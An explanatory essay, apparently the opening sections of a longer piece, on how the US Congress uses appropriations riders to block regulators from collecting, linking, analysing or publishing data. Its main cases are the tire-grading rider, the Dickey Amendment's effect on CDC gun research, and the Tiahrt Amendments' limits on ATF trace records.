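# How legislatures can starve technical regulators of data, and what this means for AI incident monitoring

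## How regulators get their data and how legislatures control the money

A technical regulator is a public body whose decisions about a hazard depend on measurements, tests or reports. Examples include agencies that oversee cars, pesticides, mines and workplaces, and the newer public offices that test artificial intelligence (AI) models or receive reports of AI failures. To learn much, these bodies need the legislature to give them both the legal power to ask for information and the money to gather and study it. In the United States, Congress usually grants the two in separate laws, so it can stop a regulator from finding something out without changing its mandate.

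Tire grading is a small example. Federal rules require manufacturers to grade passenger-car tires on treadwear, traction and heat resistance. Every year from 1996, Congress put a clause in the transport department's spending law that forbade the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to plan, finalize or implement a rule adding any other grade. Copeland (2008), in *Congressional Influence on Rulemaking and Regulation Through Appropriations Restrictions*, traced the reason to a 1998 Senate committee report. The committee wanted to stop a label showing rolling resistance, which affects how much fuel a car burns, because it thought the need unproven and the cost probably prohibitive. In 2006 the National Research Council found that drivers had almost no practical way to tell how a tire affects fuel economy. It estimated that a feasible 10 percent cut in rolling resistance could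 save one to two billion gallons of fuel a year, and it urged Congress to pay NHTSA to gather and report the data. Congress renewed the clause anyway. A 2007 energy law ordered a consumer information program on tire efficiency but ruled out permanent labels on the tires.

Legislators can fairly object that a rule costs too much or is poorly justified. But the clause forbade even planning a rule, which is when an agency would normally estimate the costs and benefits in dispute.

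### Five steps from a hazard to a published figure

Someone must be required to report a hazard, and someone must collect the reports or go out and measure it. The records must be stored so that staff can link them to one another. Analysis and publication follow. Each step takes legal authority and money, and Congress can cut one step while the others continue.

A duty to report can begin in a spending law. The US spending law for 2008 set aside at least $3.5 million for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write a rule requiring greenhouse gas reports from emitters above certain thresholds in every sector of the economy, with a draft due in nine months and a final rule in eighteen. Until an agency writes such a rule, most firms do not have to report to it, and the agency needs money for the staff time to write one.

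The same 2008 law shows how a legislature can stop data collection by cutting off its funding. One clause, aimed at the slaughter of horses for meat, barred the Agriculture Department from paying the salaries or expenses of staff to inspect horses under the Federal Meat Inspection Act. The inspection requirement itself remained law.

Firearms data has run into trouble at the next two steps, centralization and analysis. The Tiahrt Amendments, a set of spending clauses, bar the federal firearms bureau from centralizing gun dealers' records. The Dickey Amendment of 1996 barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from promoting gun control, and a long decline in gun-injury research followed.

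Publication is the easiest step to overlook, because the government keeps its data even when the public loses access. For decades the Social Security Administration released a file of reported deaths, the Death Master File, which the Commerce Department sold to insurers, scientists, genealogists and others. In late 2011 the agency dropped about 4.2 million records from the public version, citing a federal rule against disclosing deaths that it had learned of through contracts with the states. The decision was unrelated to the agency's budget. Scharf (2016) recounts in *The Problem of Appropriations Riders* that Congress then used the budget act of December 2013 to close public access to newly recorded deaths for a number of years. Supporters presented the change as a defense against identity theft. Thieves had claimed tax refunds in dead people's names, but Scharf argues that only a small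 part of the fraud traces back to the file.

### Authorizing and appropriating

An authorizing statute creates an agency, a program or a duty. An appropriation lets an agency commit public money for a stated purpose, usually for one fiscal year, which runs from October to September. *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* (Saturno, 2023), a report from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service (CRS), explains that Congress may authorize an activity and then decline to fund it. For fiscal years 2003 to 2007, for example, Congress authorized $345 million for a fund to move government business online but appropriated less than $20 million. The White House budget office then made participating agencies contribute from their own budgets, and Congress responded by demanding that its appropriations committees approve each transfer.

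Since the mid-1800s both chambers have had rules meant to keep policy out of spending bills. A clause that only withholds money gets around them because it does not formally change existing law. Sometimes an amendment's wording determines whether it is allowed. During debate on a fortifications bill for fiscal 1910, a member offered an amendment requiring that all material bought under it "shall be of American manufacture." The chair ruled it out of order, but allowed it once it was reworded to say that no money could go to anything except goods of American manufacture.

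These clauses are called limitation riders, or riders for short, and they come in two forms. One begins "none of the funds" and bans spending on a named purpose. The other uses the words "not to exceed" to cap spending for an account, an activity or a whole agency. A low enough cap has much the same effect as a ban.

The rules against making policy in spending bills are also weaker than they appear. They apply only if a member objects on the floor, and for at least two decades the House has considered most spending bills under special terms that waive nearly all such objections. Any policy provision that is enacted this way has the full force of law.

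Copeland searched the consolidated spending law for 2008 for riders on regulation and found nearly two dozen. A keyword search of that kind will miss some. They fell into four types:

- Bans on finishing one particular proposed rule. The Agriculture Department, for instance, could not complete a 2003 proposal to make states pay more toward animal and plant disease emergencies.
- Bans on a whole kind of regulatory activity. The tire clause belongs here.
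- Bans on implementing or enforcing rules. One stopped the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) from enforcing its standards against employers with ten or fewer workers in industries with below-average injury rates, though it let the agency go on conducting surveys and studies.
- Conditions. The Indian Health Service could not put a 1987 eligibility rule into effect until Congress had enacted a budget request covering its cost.

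A conditional rider can even add to what a regulator knows. In 1998 Congress required the Bureau of Land Management to pay for a National Research Council study of mining rules on federal land, due by the end of July 1999. Congress also barred the bureau from finalizing its new rules before September 30, and the study came out in late September. Later riders allowed new rules as long as they were "not inconsistent" with the study. The bureau issued them in November 2000, but industry groups still sued.

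### One year, or every year after

A rider normally expires at the end of the fiscal year it covers. Auditors and courts presume that everything in an annual spending law lasts only that long, so Congress has to pass the clause again each year to keep it in force. Congress renews many riders, sometimes after their purpose has gone. The Agriculture Department withdrew its disease-cost proposal in August 2005, but in 2008 Congress was still forbidding the department to finish it.

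A rider normally lasts one fiscal year unless it contains words of futurity, such as "and each fiscal year thereafter." A federal appeals court held in 2002 that this phrase makes a provision permanent, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, treats such wording as the clearest sign of permanence. Opponents can end an ordinary rider by keeping it out of next year's bill, but they must pass a new law to end a permanent one. House rules forbid limitations that run past the fiscal year, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the House can waive the prohibition and that the Senate has no equivalent. Whether a clause is permanent is not always obvious. GAO's *Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives* (2008) addresses a congressman's question about whether a proviso on gun-trace data was permanent law.

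Riders also vary in reach. A rider that covers funds in "this Act" binds only the agencies that the act funds. One that covers "this or any other Act" applies to the activity whatever the source of its money, and a few riders are among the provisions that apply to the whole government.

### Report language and the threat to officials

Committees also send instructions in the reports that accompany a spending bill. This report language binds an agency only if the law adopts it, as in GAO's example of the Secret Service's 2009 appropriation, which incorporated a list of itemized spending limits by reference. Otherwise, it only states what a committee expects. An agency that ignores it breaks no law, but has to ask the same committee for money the following year. The Congressional Research Service's *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (2019) notes that the CDC could have faced political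 consequences for ignoring a 1996 instruction to spend its gun-research money on something else.

Officials who violate a rider in the text of a law can face heavier penalties. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend more than Congress has appropriated, so if Congress has provided no money for a purpose, any spending on it violates the act. An agency that discovers a violation must report it to the president and Congress. The official responsible may be suspended without pay or removed. A knowing and willful violation can bring a fine of up to $5,000 and up to two years in prison.

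American Action Forum's *Antideficiency Act Primer*, citing GAO, reports that no federal employee appears to have been prosecuted under the act, though the think tank believes the possibility of prosecution improves compliance. It quotes a tax official who said of the criminal penalties in testimony, "we take it very seriously." GAO received nine reports of violations in fiscal 2024, two of them from the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents. In another year's compilation, GAO counted three violations that involved spending against a statutory restriction, the kind of restriction a rider imposes.

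The act may not restrain people at the top, as the headline of Roll Call's *Spending law unenforceable if the president wants to violate it* (2025) suggests. Lower-level officials have reason to be cautious, because approving a study that turns out to breach a rider could end their careers, while turning down a lawful study carries no penalty under the act. These incentives encourage a chilling effect, in which staff give up lawful work for fear of punishment. The vaguer the rider, the more lawful work they are likely to give up.

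In principle, certain agency officials can resolve doubts about whether a planned use of money fits the appropriation by asking GAO for an advance decision. The CDC could ask whether a particular study would count as promoting gun control, and the firearms bureau could ask whether a new computer system would amount to centralizing dealers' records.

GAO and the Justice Department disagree about which spending bans the Antideficiency Act's penalties cover. The department's lawyers concluded in 2007 that the act covers a ban only if Congress enacted it as part of the appropriation being spent. GAO's *Antideficiency Act* (2009) discusses that opinion and interprets the act more broadly. The dispute hardly matters for an ordinary annual rider, which is part of the appropriation it restricts. It could matter for a permanent rider from an old law that is applied to this year's money.

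### What a rider leaves standing

A rider cannot repeal a rule. According to Copeland, a regulation already in force remains binding even when the agency has no money to enforce it. Firms must still install the required equipment and file the required paperwork, although federal staff are unlikely to catch those that don't. A company can therefore still owe reports to an office with no money to read them. The one advantage is that the agency doesn't have to write the rule again when the rider lapses.

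Some agencies are partly funded by fees from the firms they regulate, and a ban on spending appropriated funds may not cover that income, though some legal scholars hold that all federal spending needs an appropriation. State governments enforce many EPA and OSHA rules with their own funds, and states may set workplace standards for hazards that OSHA has not covered. An agency might publish guidance in place of a rule, or a second agency with overlapping powers might take on the work. When a House committee voted in 1986 to defund the White House office that reviews regulations, the budget director, James Miller, answered that the administration would do the reviews in the White House itself or at the Justice or Commerce departments. The office kept its funding after agreeing to open up its review process.

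Congress can close these routes if it notices them. In 1999 EPA proposed raising the fees pesticide makers pay for its review of residues on food, so that industry, not taxpayers, would cover the rising cost. Congress blocked the change every year through fiscal 2004, then put its own fee schedule into law.

### Why riders pass

If a spending bill fails and nothing replaces it, the agencies it funds lose their authority to spend, whereas most bills can fail with little effect. Woon and Anderson (2012), in *Political Bargaining and the Timing of Congressional Appropriations*, therefore call spending bills "must pass." In their account, Congress typically finishes them two or three months into the fiscal year, though the 1996 bills took half the year and a government shutdown. Ryan and Minkoff, in *Legislative Gridlock and Policymaking Through the Appropriations Process*, argue that the consequences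 of failure lead legislators to put policy into spending bills when it would fail as an ordinary bill. A president who dislikes one clause can block it only by vetoing the whole bill.

Policy made in spending bills also gets less scrutiny, because the committees that know a subject best write its authorizing statutes but not those bills. The legal scholar Neal Devins argued in 1987 that the appropriations process is a poor place to make substantive policy, partly for this reason, though he accepted that riders are sometimes necessary. The death records provision is an example of this lack of scrutiny. By Scharf's account, it went into a bill to keep the government open, at the end of a bitter session, without input from key legislators or the people who used the file.

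But not every rider weakens a regulator. In 2001, after the new administration had twice postponed a stricter limit for arsenic in drinking water, Congress forbade EPA to spend money on delaying it. For several years another rider stopped a change to shipping lanes off California that a House committee feared would bring vessels too close to oil rigs.

The political scientist Jason MacDonald has done the most systematic count of riders. His *Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions* (2010) covers every policy rider in the bills that the House Appropriations Committee reported from 1993 to 2002, and every rider forbidding regulatory action from 1989 to 2009. He found that Congress uses riders regularly and on prominent issues, and uses more of them when its majorities disagree with the president. He also argued that putting riders in spending bills shields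 them from vetoes.

In a follow-up, *Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making*, MacDonald (2013) measured how long riders last. MacDonald searched two decades of spending laws for the words "no" and "none" and identified 105 distinct riders against regulations. The median rider lasted two years, but the mean was 4.88 because a few lasted for decades; the Indian Health Service clause ran from 1988 to at least 2009. MacDonald then estimated how the chance of Congress dropping a rider changes with party control. When a rider dated from divided government and one party then took both Congress and the White House, that chance rose by between 40 and 72 percent, depending on the model. The evidence that riders persist while the same division continues was weaker, and appeared only once MacDonald controlled for other factors. Congress was much less likely to drop riders on independent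 commissions. MacDonald had expected this, since a friendly new president has less influence over a commission and Congress has more reason to keep the ban. Making a regulator independent of the president may therefore prolong the riders that Congress imposes on it.

The 105 riders are all against regulations, so the count could easily miss a clause that forbids a study or the linking of two databases. The figures are a guide to how riders behave, not a complete count of restrictions on data. A count of enacted riders also leaves out the ones that worked as threats. In 2001 the House voted to bar the transport department from processing applications by Mexican trucking companies to operate in the United States, and President George W. Bush threatened a veto. The final law replaced the ban with safety standards that the trucks had to meet and $140 million for border inspection stations, so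 a rider that never took effect gave the regulator more inspections than the administration had planned.

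## When a ban on advocacy ends research

A legislature can shut down a line of research without forbidding it. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from spending its injury prevention money on promoting gun control. The clause did not mention research, and CDC officials believed they could go on studying gun injuries, but over the following years they did less and less of this research.

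### The 1993 study and the 1996 rider

By the early 1990s the CDC was funding research on guns as a cause of injury. In 1993 a CDC-funded study led by the physician Arthur Kellermann linked keeping a gun at home to nearly three times the risk of homicide there. The study was observational, so it could not rule out that people already in danger were more likely to keep a gun. A later meta-analysis of 16 observational studies, cited in *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* (Chien, Gakh and colleagues, 2020), also tied access to a gun to higher risks of suicide and of being killed by someone else.

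The National Rifle Association (NRA), which lobbies for gun owners, had been advertising guns as protection for families, and it attacked the research. Mark Rosenberg, who then headed the CDC's injury center, recalled in The Politic's *The Right to Research* that the NRA told members they would lose all their guns if the research continued.

In 1996 a House committee proposed cutting the CDC's budget by $2.6 million, the amount the agency had reportedly spent on gun violence research the year before. The final law left the total unchanged, but the accompanying report directed the same $2.6 million to the study of traumatic brain injury. Jay Dickey, a Republican representative from Arkansas, also added a rider providing that none of the CDC's injury prevention funds "may be used to advocate or promote gun control." According to the Congressional Research Service, Dickey argued that the CDC's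 earlier recommendations on firearms showed an "emotional antigun agenda" and amounted to political advocacy at public expense.

The gun research lost its $2.6 million through what was, on paper, a transfer, though many later accounts, including some by CDC officials, describe it as a budget cut.

Nothing in the Dickey Amendment extends it beyond one fiscal year, so Congress has to renew it every year, and it has done so. Since fiscal 2012 it has covered the whole Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), including the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most federal medical research.

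### How lawful work stopped

The trouble began when Congress left "advocate" and "promote" undefined in the rider. CDC officials said in GAO's *Personal Firearms* (2017) that they took the rider to cover advocacy, not data collection or scientific research. But a finding that guns at home raise the risk of death is useful to people who want stricter gun laws, so a hostile reader could call publishing it promotion.

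In 2015 a House Appropriations Committee report described the rider as a bar on spending for gun research. The committee wrote that the purpose was to prevent activities, including data collection, that "could be used in any manner to result in a future policy" limiting access to guns. Greenberg (2018), in *Spending bill's gun research line*, points out that this went well beyond the text of the law. Report language does not bind an agency, and two years later the committee went back to the original wording. But under the 2015 version, nobody planning a study could have known whether it was allowed, because that depended on what others might do with the results.

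CDC officials told GAO that they had limited firearm research over time partly because of the loss of the $2.6 million, and partly because they learned that further cuts were possible if the research continued. By Rosenberg's account, members of Congress saw the rider as a compromise that saved the CDC's injury prevention work as a whole. An administrator deciding on a gun study therefore had to consider how it might affect programs unrelated to guns.

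Rosenberg told The Politic that individual members of Congress could also write to a research center and accuse it of violating the amendment, and that answering could take months. Even a center that had done nothing wrong had to respond. David Hemenway, who directs an injury research center at Harvard, told Greenberg that the CDC expected to "get hauled before Congress" and be threatened with funding cuts if a study suggested that more guns were bad for public health.

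Officials also risked their careers, because misjudging the rider exposed them to penalties under the Antideficiency Act. The CDC briefly kept funding some studies of guns and injury after 1996, but Rosenberg lost his job in 1999, and the funding then collapsed.

Researchers outside the agency moved toward subjects that had funding. One at Harvard told GAO about having to work on obesity and other subjects as well as guns, and about discouraging students from specializing in guns because they could not make a living at it. Alexander McCourt of Johns Hopkins described doctoral students who avoided the field because it offered no government funding. When Cassandra Crifasi, now at Johns Hopkins, entered the field around 2010, she could count fewer than ten people in public health who worked on gun violence full time. A field that small is hard to revive because even a willing funder receives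 few strong applications. Justice Department officials, whose department was not under such a rider, told GAO that very few people had the expertise to do the research.

By this stage the CDC was avoiding the subject even where no money was at stake. In *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*, Betz, Ranney and Wintemute (2016) found that the alphabetical index of the agency's website listed more than 2,300 topics, including "fireworks" and "nail guns," but had no entry for "gun" or "firearm." Andrew Morral, who directs a gun research program at the RAND Corporation, called the overall result a "chilling effect" on administrators' willingness to fund gun studies.

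Some of the missing research would have been useful to gun owners who oppose any new law. The firearms industry's trade association had given out 37 million safety kits with locking devices by 2017. GAO found only five studies that tested whether giving people such devices changes how they store their guns, and all five found that it did. In one, researchers gave steel gun cabinets to households in six Alaskan villages. The share of households with unlocked guns fell from 95 to 35 percent within a year among those that received cabinets first.

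### Three agencies compared

The CDC, the NIH and the Justice Department's research arm, the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), have all paid for gun research, under different degrees of pressure.

NIH officials told GAO that the rider did not stop them from funding firearm studies. The Congressional Research Service describes the health agencies as disagreeing about how much the rider limits them, but GAO recorded nearly the same legal reading at the NIH and the CDC, which both thought research was allowed. The CDC differed because Congress had taken its gun research money and let it know that more cuts could follow. That is good evidence that the threat of cuts discouraged research more than the rider's wording did.

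The comparison is imperfect because the rider reached the NIH some 15 years after the original fight, and the NIH has a far larger budget to spread the risk over. The NIH also funded little firearm research. Betz and colleagues counted three NIH studies explicitly about firearm injury in the three years after President Barack Obama told the health agencies, in January 2013, to sponsor research into the causes of gun violence.

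The NIJ was never subject to the rider. It kept funding gun studies after 1996 and awarded nearly $2 million for them in 2014. But Justice Department officials told GAO that they had also struggled to support a consistent body of work.

The NIJ, which carried on after the CDC withdrew, also funds different research, mostly on crime. *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) sorted federally funded papers by agency and subject. None of the NIJ's 60 papers was an experiment, and suicide came up in only 4 of them, compared with 57 percent of the papers that health agencies had supported. Yet most gun deaths are suicides, about 27,600 of an estimated 44,400 in 2024, according to *Systematic Review of Nonmedical Costs of Firearm Injury* (Hutton, Lefler and colleagues, 2026).

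### How large the gap was, and how much of it the rider caused

David Stark and Nigam Shah published the best-known estimate of the shortfall in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2017. For each of the 30 leading causes of death in the United States, they counted the medical papers from 2004 to 2015 and added up federal grants. They then compared the amount of research on each cause with the number of people it killed.

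Sepsis, a dangerous complication of infection, kills about as many Americans as guns do; gun research received about 0.7 percent as much funding and produced about 4 percent as many papers. Sepsis is a very different problem, but gun research also trailed research on other causes of injury, such as car crashes and poisoning. Research funding for heart disease, and for influenza and pneumonia, was roughly in line with the deaths they cause.

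The analysis covers only years after the rider, so it measures a gap without showing when or why the gap opened. It may also overstate the gap somewhat, because most gun deaths are suicides and much general research on suicide would not count as research on guns.

Chien and colleagues calculated gun research's share of all papers in the clinical, life, and social and behavioral sciences for each year from 1981 to 2018. To find the gun papers, they searched a large database of journals with 770 combinations of keywords, screened the results by hand, and kept only studies of the United States. They then used joinpoint regression, which fits a series of straight lines to the logarithm of the share and estimates from the data the years where the slope changes. The rider was not an input to the model. Within each stretch, the model is log(gun papers) = a + b × year + log(all papers), so the slope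 b gives the yearly percentage change in the share.

| Years | Yearly change in gun research's share of papers | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1996 | up 17.8% | Rider enacted at the end of the period |
| 1996–2002 | up 3.0%, not distinguishable from zero | $2.6 million redirected; Rosenberg leaves in 1999 |
| 2002–2011 | down 8.4% | Rider in force at the CDC |
| 2011–2018 | up 20.4% | Rider extended to all of HHS; presidential memorandum in 2013 |

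At 8.4 percent a year, the share fell by more than half between 2002 and 2011.

Several details suggest that the rider was responsible. Growth stalled in 1996, the year Congress passed it. Clinical research, which one would expect to depend most on health agencies, had been growing by 21 percent a year and stopped growing then, while social and behavioral research kept growing until 2001. The delay before the outright decline also fits this explanation, because papers appear years after the grants that paid for them.

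Other details fit this explanation less well. Once social and behavioral research began to decline, it fell by nearly 10 percent a year, even though criminologists relied mostly on crime data and needed the CDC less. The recovery began around 2011, just as Congress was extending the rider to more agencies. The rate of gun deaths fell from 1993 to 2000 and then leveled off, which may have made the subject seem less urgent to funders and journals.

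Some data were lost for reasons other than fear. The CDC's large telephone survey on health asked about guns in the home in every state in 2001, 2002 and 2004, while the rider was in force. After 2004, the state officials who help run the survey voted to make room for other topics by dropping the questions on guns, drunk driving and every other injury topic except seat belts. States could still add the gun questions at their own expense, but few did, and in 2017 GAO found that the most recent national estimates of how people store guns were about 15 years old.

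The rider and the pressure around it probably account for most of the CDC's own retreat, since its officials gave the lost money and the threat of more cuts as their reasons. It is much less certain how much of the wider fall in publications resulted from that retreat. Neither analysis can separate the rider's effect from the effects of the lost money and the falling death rate. Chien and colleagues suggest only that limited federal funding may explain part of the decline.

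### Was the CDC campaigning?

Gun rights groups dispute this account. *CDC Statements Resurrect Concerns Over Agency's Past Anti-gun Advocacy* (2022), an article in the NRA magazine America's 1st Freedom, argues that the CDC and the researchers it paid had openly campaigned for gun control for more than a decade before 1996. On this view, Congress only stopped taxpayers from funding one side of a political argument and never banned research, and the agency's complaints about such a mild clause confirmed its bias. Others could still pay for advocacy, and private donors and state governments did.

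The magazine also criticizes grants the CDC made after its funding resumed. Nearly $350,000 went to a surgeon who had called on lawmakers to act on gun violence and signed a professional society's statement supporting restrictions on semi-automatic firearms.

The concern is legitimate. An agency that decides on its policy before looking for evidence is a poor source of evidence, and gun owners have reason to object to paying for it. People who document the shortage of gun research also often have a conflict of interest, because they would receive the money. Megan Ranney, whose CDC grant the magazine singles out as frivolous, co-wrote both the 2016 editorial by Betz and colleagues and the 2026 funding study by Lin and colleagues. However, these researchers' counts come from published papers and public grant records that others can check.

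Rosenberg replies that the law already prohibited the CDC from lobbying and that the CDC never did any. If so, the rider added little as a legal rule and mattered mainly as a warning. The magazine is right that the text never banned research, but the House committee's 2015 report shows that some of the rider's supporters thought it did. Congress could have defined advocacy or asked for an audit of particular grants. Instead, it redirected the entire $2.6 million, which took money from every gun study, whether or not anyone had accused it of bias.

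Dickey came to regret the outcome. He and Rosenberg clashed at a hearing in 1996, but they became friends and wrote newspaper articles together in favor of research. In an open letter to Congress in December 2015, Dickey wrote that research could have continued without infringing on gun owners' rights, just as highway research had gone on without eliminating the car.

Rosenberg does not want Congress to repeal the rider, because it lets members who support the research tell voters that none of the money can go to promoting gun control.

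### The money comes back

Obama and Congress each tried to clarify the rider before any new money came. In a 2013 memorandum, Obama told the CDC to study gun violence, but only as far as existing appropriations allowed. In March 2018, Congress approved a statement accompanying that year's spending law, with a sentence noting that the HHS secretary had said the CDC had the authority to study the causes of gun violence. The secretary, Alex Azar, had told a House committee the month before that the rider did not impede the department's research.

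Daniel Webster, a researcher at Johns Hopkins, told Greenberg that the sentence changed nothing, because the rider had never barred such studies and Congress still had not set aside money for them.

The spending laws for fiscal 2020 provided $25 million for firearm research, split equally between the CDC and the NIH, but left the rider in place. Lin and colleagues found that from 2020 to 2022 the NIH awarded an average of about $33.5 million a year for research on preventing firearm injury, the CDC $16.3 million and the NIJ $2.1 million. The NIH and CDC figures exceed the earmark, probably because they cover a broadly defined subject and include grants from other budgets. Support from all federal agencies produced about 65 papers a year.

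Morral estimated that about a hundred funded projects were under way by the summer of 2022. That November, a national conference on the subject drew more than 600 people. Morral credits the changes to the Dickey Amendment, but one of the examples, a randomized trial in Philadelphia, does not quite fit. In that trial, gun violence fell near vacant lots that researchers had cleaned up and planted. The results appeared in early 2018, before the clarification took effect, so the NIH must have paid for the trial under the old arrangements. That fits what NIH officials told GAO about the rider, and it suggests that a study of vacant lots was easier to fund than a study of guns.

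New grants could not supply data that nobody had collected. *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* (Million, Bossaller and Gidakovic, 2025) reports interviews with 15 researchers and staff, who described the data they lacked and together named 43 separate sources. Health, police and social records were kept in different places and used different definitions. Data on shooting survivors were especially patchy, because some victims never seek care and hospitals do not always record a wound as a gunshot. Few sources gave figures for individual neighborhoods, which local prevention programs need. One interviewee had been "trying for years" to get gun violence data from their own state, while Colorado had linked records on injuries, criminal histories and food assistance.

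The sample was small, and its purpose was to improve a data archive. Some of the obstacles, such as medical privacy law, are unrelated to the rider. But consistent records take years of steady funding to build, and nobody can now survey households as they were in 2010.

### The injury center in 2025 and 2026

The next threat came from the executive branch. In March 2025 HHS announced a reorganization that would have abolished the CDC's injury center and moved some of its work into a new agency, the Administration for a Healthy America. Layoffs that spring removed many of the center's staff. The White House budget office also froze money Congress had approved for five of the center's programs, including firearm research. According to *Senate and House committees reject plan to eliminate CDC Injury Center*, the office lifted the freeze on August 20, less than six weeks before the fiscal year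 ended.

Both appropriations committees declined to abolish the center, but they disagreed about funding its gun research. The Senate committee approved its fiscal 2026 bill by 26 votes to 3 on July 31, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, and kept the research funding unchanged. The House committee's bill, which passed in September without Democratic support, gave that research no money. It also gave no money to other programs, including the National Violent Death Reporting System, according to *House Republicans defund critical gun violence prevention programs* (2025), a statement from Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws. That system gathers details of violent deaths from the states, so the bill would have cut off data collection as well as the studies that use the data.

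Negotiators dropped the House cuts. They reached a bipartisan agreement in late January 2026, according to CT Mirror. The American Public Health Association (APHA) reported level funding for the injury center and $25 million for gun violence research, again split equally between the CDC and the NIH.

The dispute resumed within months. The administration again asked Congress to approve the reorganization, and Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again*, expected Congress to refuse again. The House committee rejected both the reorganization and a plan to cut the CDC by nearly half, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). But the committee's own bill, approved in June 2026, would once more end the firearm research program. House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the loss at $12.5 million, the CDC's half of the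 money. Giffords' *House Republicans advance bill to defund critical gun violence prevention programs* (2026) gives $25 million, which would include the NIH's half.

The Senate committee released its own bill in November (KFF, *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations*, 2026), and the two chambers have not yet agreed on a final version. The agencies are running on a stopgap law that ends on December 11, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' proposed *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend it to March 19, 2027. Stopgap laws generally continue the previous year's amounts and conditions, so for now the CDC keeps its $12.5 million and remains subject to the rider.

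## Bans on linking, keeping and sharing records

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) licenses gun dealers and enforces federal gun laws. In mid-2025 it held about 1.3 billion images of old sales records, and it handles more than 600,000 requests a year to find out who bought a gun. But Congress restricts how ATF stores and searches its records and who else may see the results. Most of these restrictions are permanent, unlike the Dickey Amendment.

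Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, dealers record each gun sale and keep the records at their shops, and ATF can consult them to trace a gun used in a crime. In 1978 ATF proposed that dealers report most of their sales to it every quarter. The reports would have left out buyers' names and addresses, but opponents feared that they would lead to a national gun registry. Congress responded with a rider that forbade ATF to spend money on consolidating or centralizing dealers' records. It renewed the ban every year until the spending law for fiscal 2012 made it permanent by adding the word "hereafter."

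Starting in 2003, Congress added more riders, known as the Tiahrt Amendments after Todd Tiahrt, a Republican representative from Kansas. The Congressional Research Service counts the earlier ban as one of them, although it is 25 years older.

### Tracing a gun

Police request a trace when they recover a gun and want to know how its holder got it. They send the gun's maker and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center in West Virginia, usually through a website called eTrace. ATF's *Fact Sheet* for fiscal 2025 counts 654,879 requests, up from about 373,000 ten years earlier.

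The center's staff first check the bureau's own databases. One holds the reports that dealers must file when a customer buys two or more handguns within five business days, and a match there gives the buyer's name at once. But staff completed only about 4 percent of traces with these reports in fiscal 2015. Usually they have to contact the manufacturer or importer, which looks up the wholesaler that bought the gun. The wholesaler identifies the dealer, and the dealer finds the form the buyer filled out.

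Because of the ban on consolidation, the staff must follow this chain one company at a time. By ATF's count, a successful trace passes through 3.5 licensed businesses on average, and the law gives each 24 hours to answer. The bureau aims to finish urgent traces within a day and routine ones within a week. Many large manufacturers and wholesalers speed up tracing by letting the center query their records online. According to ATF's *Fact Sheet* on the tracing center, staff can search only by serial number, and the data stay with the company. About a third of completed traces used this system in fiscal 2015.

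A trace can fail at the dealer because the gun does not appear in the sales records. Someone may have stolen it, or the dealer may have sold it off the books. Dealers must report missing guns within 48 hours, but a shop that never counts its stock may not notice one is missing until police find it. One of the Tiahrt Amendments stops ATF from requiring dealers to take a physical inventory. Inspections only partly make up for this. ATF carried out 8,472 compliance inspections of firearms licensees in fiscal 2025, enough to reach about one licensee in nine, excluding the nearly 50,000 collectors who hold licenses. The most common violation was failing to keep accurate, complete and timely records of guns coming in and going out.

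Traces take the most work when the dealer has closed. Dealers who go out of business must send their records to the tracing center within 30 days. A 1996 rider, now permanent, forbids ATF to retrieve these records electronically by name. To comply with both this rider and the ban on consolidation, ATF scans paper records as images without text recognition and converts any searchable files to images too. To find a sale, staff call up the images filed under the dealer's license number, narrow them by date and read through them, sometimes thousands of pages for one gun. They completed 134,226 traces this way in fiscal 2015. ATF's figures for 2025 imply that roughly 250,000 traces that year relied on closed dealers' records, which were arriving at about 6.8 million a month.

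ATF estimates that roughly 75 percent of trace requests produce a lead. After a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in July 2022, an urgent trace of the gun left at the scene identified its buyer, and police arrested him within hours. But traces usually stop at the first retail buyer, because a private resale leaves no dealer's record.

The sale also creates a second, short-lived record. Before handing over a gun, a dealer has the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) check whether the buyer may legally own one. Since fiscal 2004 Congress has required the FBI to destroy the buyer's identifying details within 24 hours of clearing the sale. According to Giffords, corrupt dealers may hide illegal sales by running the check on someone with a clean record. Investigators could detect this from patterns in the records, but the FBI has to delete the names before a pattern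 could appear.

### Who may see the results

ATF stores trace results in its Firearms Trace System, which records where police recovered each gun, who sold it and who had it. Chicago won a court order for this data under the Freedom of Information Act, and a federal appeals court upheld the order in 2002. *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. ATF*, a 2026 case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes how Congress then blocked the release. The first Tiahrt Amendment, in 2003, forbade ATF to spend money answering such requests, and Congress reworded the ban the following year. The appeals court ruled that Chicago could still have the data if it paid for a court-appointed expert to retrieve them. In the next spending law, Congress made the data "immune from legal process," and the court reversed itself.

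The current rider lets ATF share trace data with police, prosecutors and national security agencies, which cannot make it public. It also keeps the data out of civil lawsuits, except in cases that ATF brings to enforce gun law. ATF may still publish statistics.

In 2023 Baltimore asked ATF which ten dealers had sold the most guns recovered in the city from 2018 through 2022. City officials had data on who was likely to shoot someone or be shot, but not on where the guns were likely to come from. The city's complaint, Everytown Law's *Baltimore v. ATF* (2023), described the trace database as the only source of this information. Baltimore offered to pay so that ATF would not have to use appropriated money. ATF refused, and in January 2026 the court ruled in its favor. According to Everytown Law's *Obtaining Data from ATF and Defendants in Discovery*, a guide for people suing the gun industry,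 the judge held that ATF may publish totals on its own initiative but may not release them to people who request them for publication.

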